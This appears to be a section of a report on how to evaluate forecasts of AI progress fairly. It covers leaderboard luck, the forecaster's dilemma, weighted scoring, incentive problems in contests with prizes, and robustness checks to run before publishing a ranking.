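Testing everyone on a leaderboard produces false winners. Dominus compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with the market prices they had seen. The market outscored 442 of them, and none demonstrably beat it. If all 527 had been exactly as good as the market, about 26 would be expected to pass a one-sided test at the 5% level by luck. The top person on a leaderboard of 413 benefits from the same kind of luck.

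A p-value also applies only to the comparison being tested. The Forecasting Research Institute based its finding of parity between AI systems and superforecasters on one-sided p-values from 0.14 to 0.41. Dominus notes that these p-values don't show whether either group beat the market.

The most convincing test of a ranking is whether it holds in a second contest. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* explains that most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a geopolitical tournament funded by the US intelligence community. Some of them must have been lucky that year, but later research found that superforecasters stayed accurate over several years of geopolitical questions, which luck would not explain. No comparable record exists yet for forecasts of AI progress.

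### Judging forecasters only on surprises

People usually look back at forecasts after something dramatic has happened. Lerch and colleagues show that this habit rewards the wrong forecasters, a problem they call the *forecaster's dilemma*. If scorers look only at catastrophes, forecasters do well by always predicting one.

They demonstrate this with a simulation of 10,000 outcomes. Each outcome is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can know in advance and unpredictable noise, which contributes two-thirds of the variance. The skilled forecaster predicts the knowable part. An uninformed forecaster always predicts zero, the overall average. An extremist adds 2.5 to every skilled forecast.

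| Forecaster | Average absolute error, all outcomes | Average absolute error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Uninformed | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. When an outcome is unusually high, the noise was typically high too. When the outcome is 2, the skilled forecast averages only 0.67, which is the right forecast given what anyone could have known, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is closer to 2. Scoring full distributions does not solve the problem, because the extremist also has the best CRPS and log score on the highest 5% of outcomes. The effect disappears only when the noise is small enough for skilled forecasters to foresee most of the extremes.

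Someone who cares mainly about rapid AI progress can still emphasise it without this bias. The method is to weight the thresholds in CRPS instead of selecting the outcomes:

weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) × (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

The weight w(x) might be 1 for benchmark scores above 80% and 0 below. The scorer applies it to every question, including those where AI never got near 80%, so a forecaster who always predicts spectacular progress is penalized whenever it doesn't happen. In the simulation, the extremist again ranks last with a weighted score of 0.575, but the score barely separates the skilled forecaster (0.018) from the uninformed one (0.019). Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were generally no better than ordinary scores for testing which forecaster was more accurate. They see no obvious similar remedy for point forecasts.

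Grouping questions by forecast is a safer way to look for bias than grouping them by outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) illustrates this with supermarket sales. Even when forecasts are perfectly calibrated, every product that sold nothing on a given day had a forecast that was too high, because a forecast can't be negative, and the best-selling products tend to have forecasts that were too low. To find a real bias, a manager should take all the products with a forecast of about ten sales and check whether they sold ten on average. For AI milestones, the equivalent is an ordinary calibration check.

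### Todd's comparison of four groups

Todd's October 2026 review ranked AI experts ahead of superforecasters and the public, and found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Todd considers his own forecasts better than most, but also too slow. Only part of this comparison is exposed to the forecaster's dilemma.

The sounder part uses five formal forecasts that Todd made as a LEAP panel member, on questions the organisers fixed in advance. Todd reports all five, including the ones that went well.

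| Question | Typical or group forecast | What happened | Todd's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 94% by September 2026 | 32% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Below Todd's | 53% by the end of 2025 | 23% |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 | 6 hours |
| Share of work tasks that people do with AI, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | Interval included 5.7% |
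| AI company revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion for two companies (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 | $225 billion for leading companies |

Four of these questions were not due until the end of 2026. As with milestones, an October check can therefore show that a forecast was too low, but not yet that it was too high. This matters for Todd's own revenue forecast, which Todd says may turn out to be too optimistic, but not for the typical forecasts, because AI had already reached or passed all of them. The five misses in the same direction probably share a cause, so they are weaker evidence than five independent misses would be. But the FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro misses are so large that it seems safe to conclude that most people expected slower progress over this period.

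The mathematics example is different because Todd chose the AI Impacts question after AI had solved a famous problem. Todd also names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who had predicted such progress. Choosing the question and the person after the event favours the extremist. Schmidt may have had good reasons for his prediction, but a single success can't show that. A fair test would include his other dated predictions about AI.

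The verdict on company leaders has a similar weakness, because they did not answer a fixed list of questions and the result depends on which of their public statements someone remembers. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months happened in six to 18. This rule came from looking back at the same 18 months, so the next set of predictions would be a better test of it. The rule also allows for errors of up to a factor of three, but Todd's own FrontierMath forecast was off by a factor of more than four. On the paths used earlier, Todd expected a score of 94% to take 56 to 62 months from August 2025, and it took 13.

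A group that always expects fast progress can look good when progress is fast, but the AI Digest survey shows that this is not guaranteed. In 2025, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks no better than the rest, and Cotra's benchmark forecasts were mostly too high. To tell whether the leaders' accuracy came from knowledge or from a habit of expecting fast progress, we would need to include some questions on which AI progress was slower than expected.

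Todd ranks superforecasters below AI experts, and this part of his ranking has the most outside support. The XPT found the same order on its four AI questions, and Steinhardt's benchmark experiment suggested it too. Because the three comparisons used different questions and started in different years, together they are much better evidence than any one alone. However, language models improved quickly during all three, and nobody has yet compared the two groups over a period when AI progress stalled.

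### Why prizes for first place reward exaggeration

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts when people want the best average score, but contest entrants often want to come first. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple case in which two people forecast one event and the better score wins a prize. One believes the chance is 80% and the other reports 90%.

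If the first person honestly reports 80%, they win only when the event does not happen, which they expect 20% of the time. If they instead report 95%, which they know is a worse forecast, they win whenever the event happens, so their chance of winning rises to 80%.

Real contestants do this. Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, who modelled the other entrants' likely forecasts as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to win a prize. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) cites another winner who openly aimed to maximise the chance of winning instead of the accuracy of each answer.

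Exaggerated forecasts are more likely to top a ranking when the questions are linked. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election that affects many other outcomes, where the entrant most likely to rank first treats the result as certain. In forecasts of AI progress, the shared cause is the overall speed of progress. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a fast year and a slow year are equally likely, and that ten events each have a 90% chance in a fast year and a 10% chance in a slow one. The honest forecast is 50% for each event, with a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who answers 90% every time can expect 0.09 in a fast year and 0.73 in a slow one. The average, 0.41, is much worse, but in a fast year this person will usually beat every honest entrant.

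After a year of fast AI progress, the top of a leaderboard will tend to include people who gambled on fast progress as well as people who had good reasons to expect it. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters on several separate periods. A gambler with an even chance of coming first in each period would come first in three out of three only one time in eight.

#### Choosing the winner by lottery

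Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always give forecasters a strict reason to be honest. Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts have better odds. For n forecasters and a single event, with a proper score that runs from 0 to 1, a forecaster's chance of winning is

chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

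The chances always add up to 1. Forecasters can't control other people's scores, so they can improve their odds only by improving their own expected score, which they do by reporting what they believe. In the earlier example, using 1 minus the Brier score, the person who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning if they report 80% and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%.

The drawback is that luck mostly decides the winner. When there are many events, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. But this method guarantees honesty only if forecasters believe the events are unrelated, and most questions about AI progress are related. Their single-event method extends to linked events, but it guarantees only that the most accurate forecaster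 has a better chance of winning than anyone else.

Organisers who want accurate AI forecasts more than publicity could avoid this issue by paying all forecasters according to their scores, or by naming a group of good forecasters without ranking them. A public leaderboard with no prize money still creates some of the same incentive, because being first brings attention.

### Checks to run before publishing a ranking

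A scorer can test most rankings in an afternoon. The planned ranking comes first, and the scorer should then:

- recompute it on another scale, such as percentages in place of logits;
- recompute it with another score, such as the Brier score in place of the log score, or a count of questions won;
- change the weights, at least from equal questions to equal categories;
- repeat it for only those people who answered most of the questions;
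- drop each question in turn, and then each group of linked questions;
- resample the questions and record how often each person keeps their place;
- publish the formula, the data and every change of order that these checks produce.

The table applies some of these checks to Yara and Zack. Lower numbers are better except in the row for questions won.

| Check | Yara | Zack | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
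| Planned score: logits and log ratios, equal weights | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yara |
| Log ratios for every question | 0.35 | 0.24 | Zack |
| Average percentage error | 45% | 25% | Zack |
| Questions won | 5 | 2 | Yara |
| Equal weight for benchmarks, revenue and public concern | 0.77 | 0.43 | Zack |
| Planned score without SWE-bench Verified | 0.52 | 0.51 | Zack |
| Planned score without OSWorld | 0.51 | 0.50 | Zack |
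| Planned score without Cybench | 0.42 | 0.45 | Yara |
| Planned score without revenue | 0.38 | 0.60 | Yara |

Yara wins under the planned rule and stays ahead if any one of RE-Bench, FrontierMath or public concern is dropped. But removing either of two other questions reverses the order, as does using a different scale or a different set of weights. The scorer should report a tie and add that Yara did better on every benchmark and Zack did better on both non-benchmark questions.
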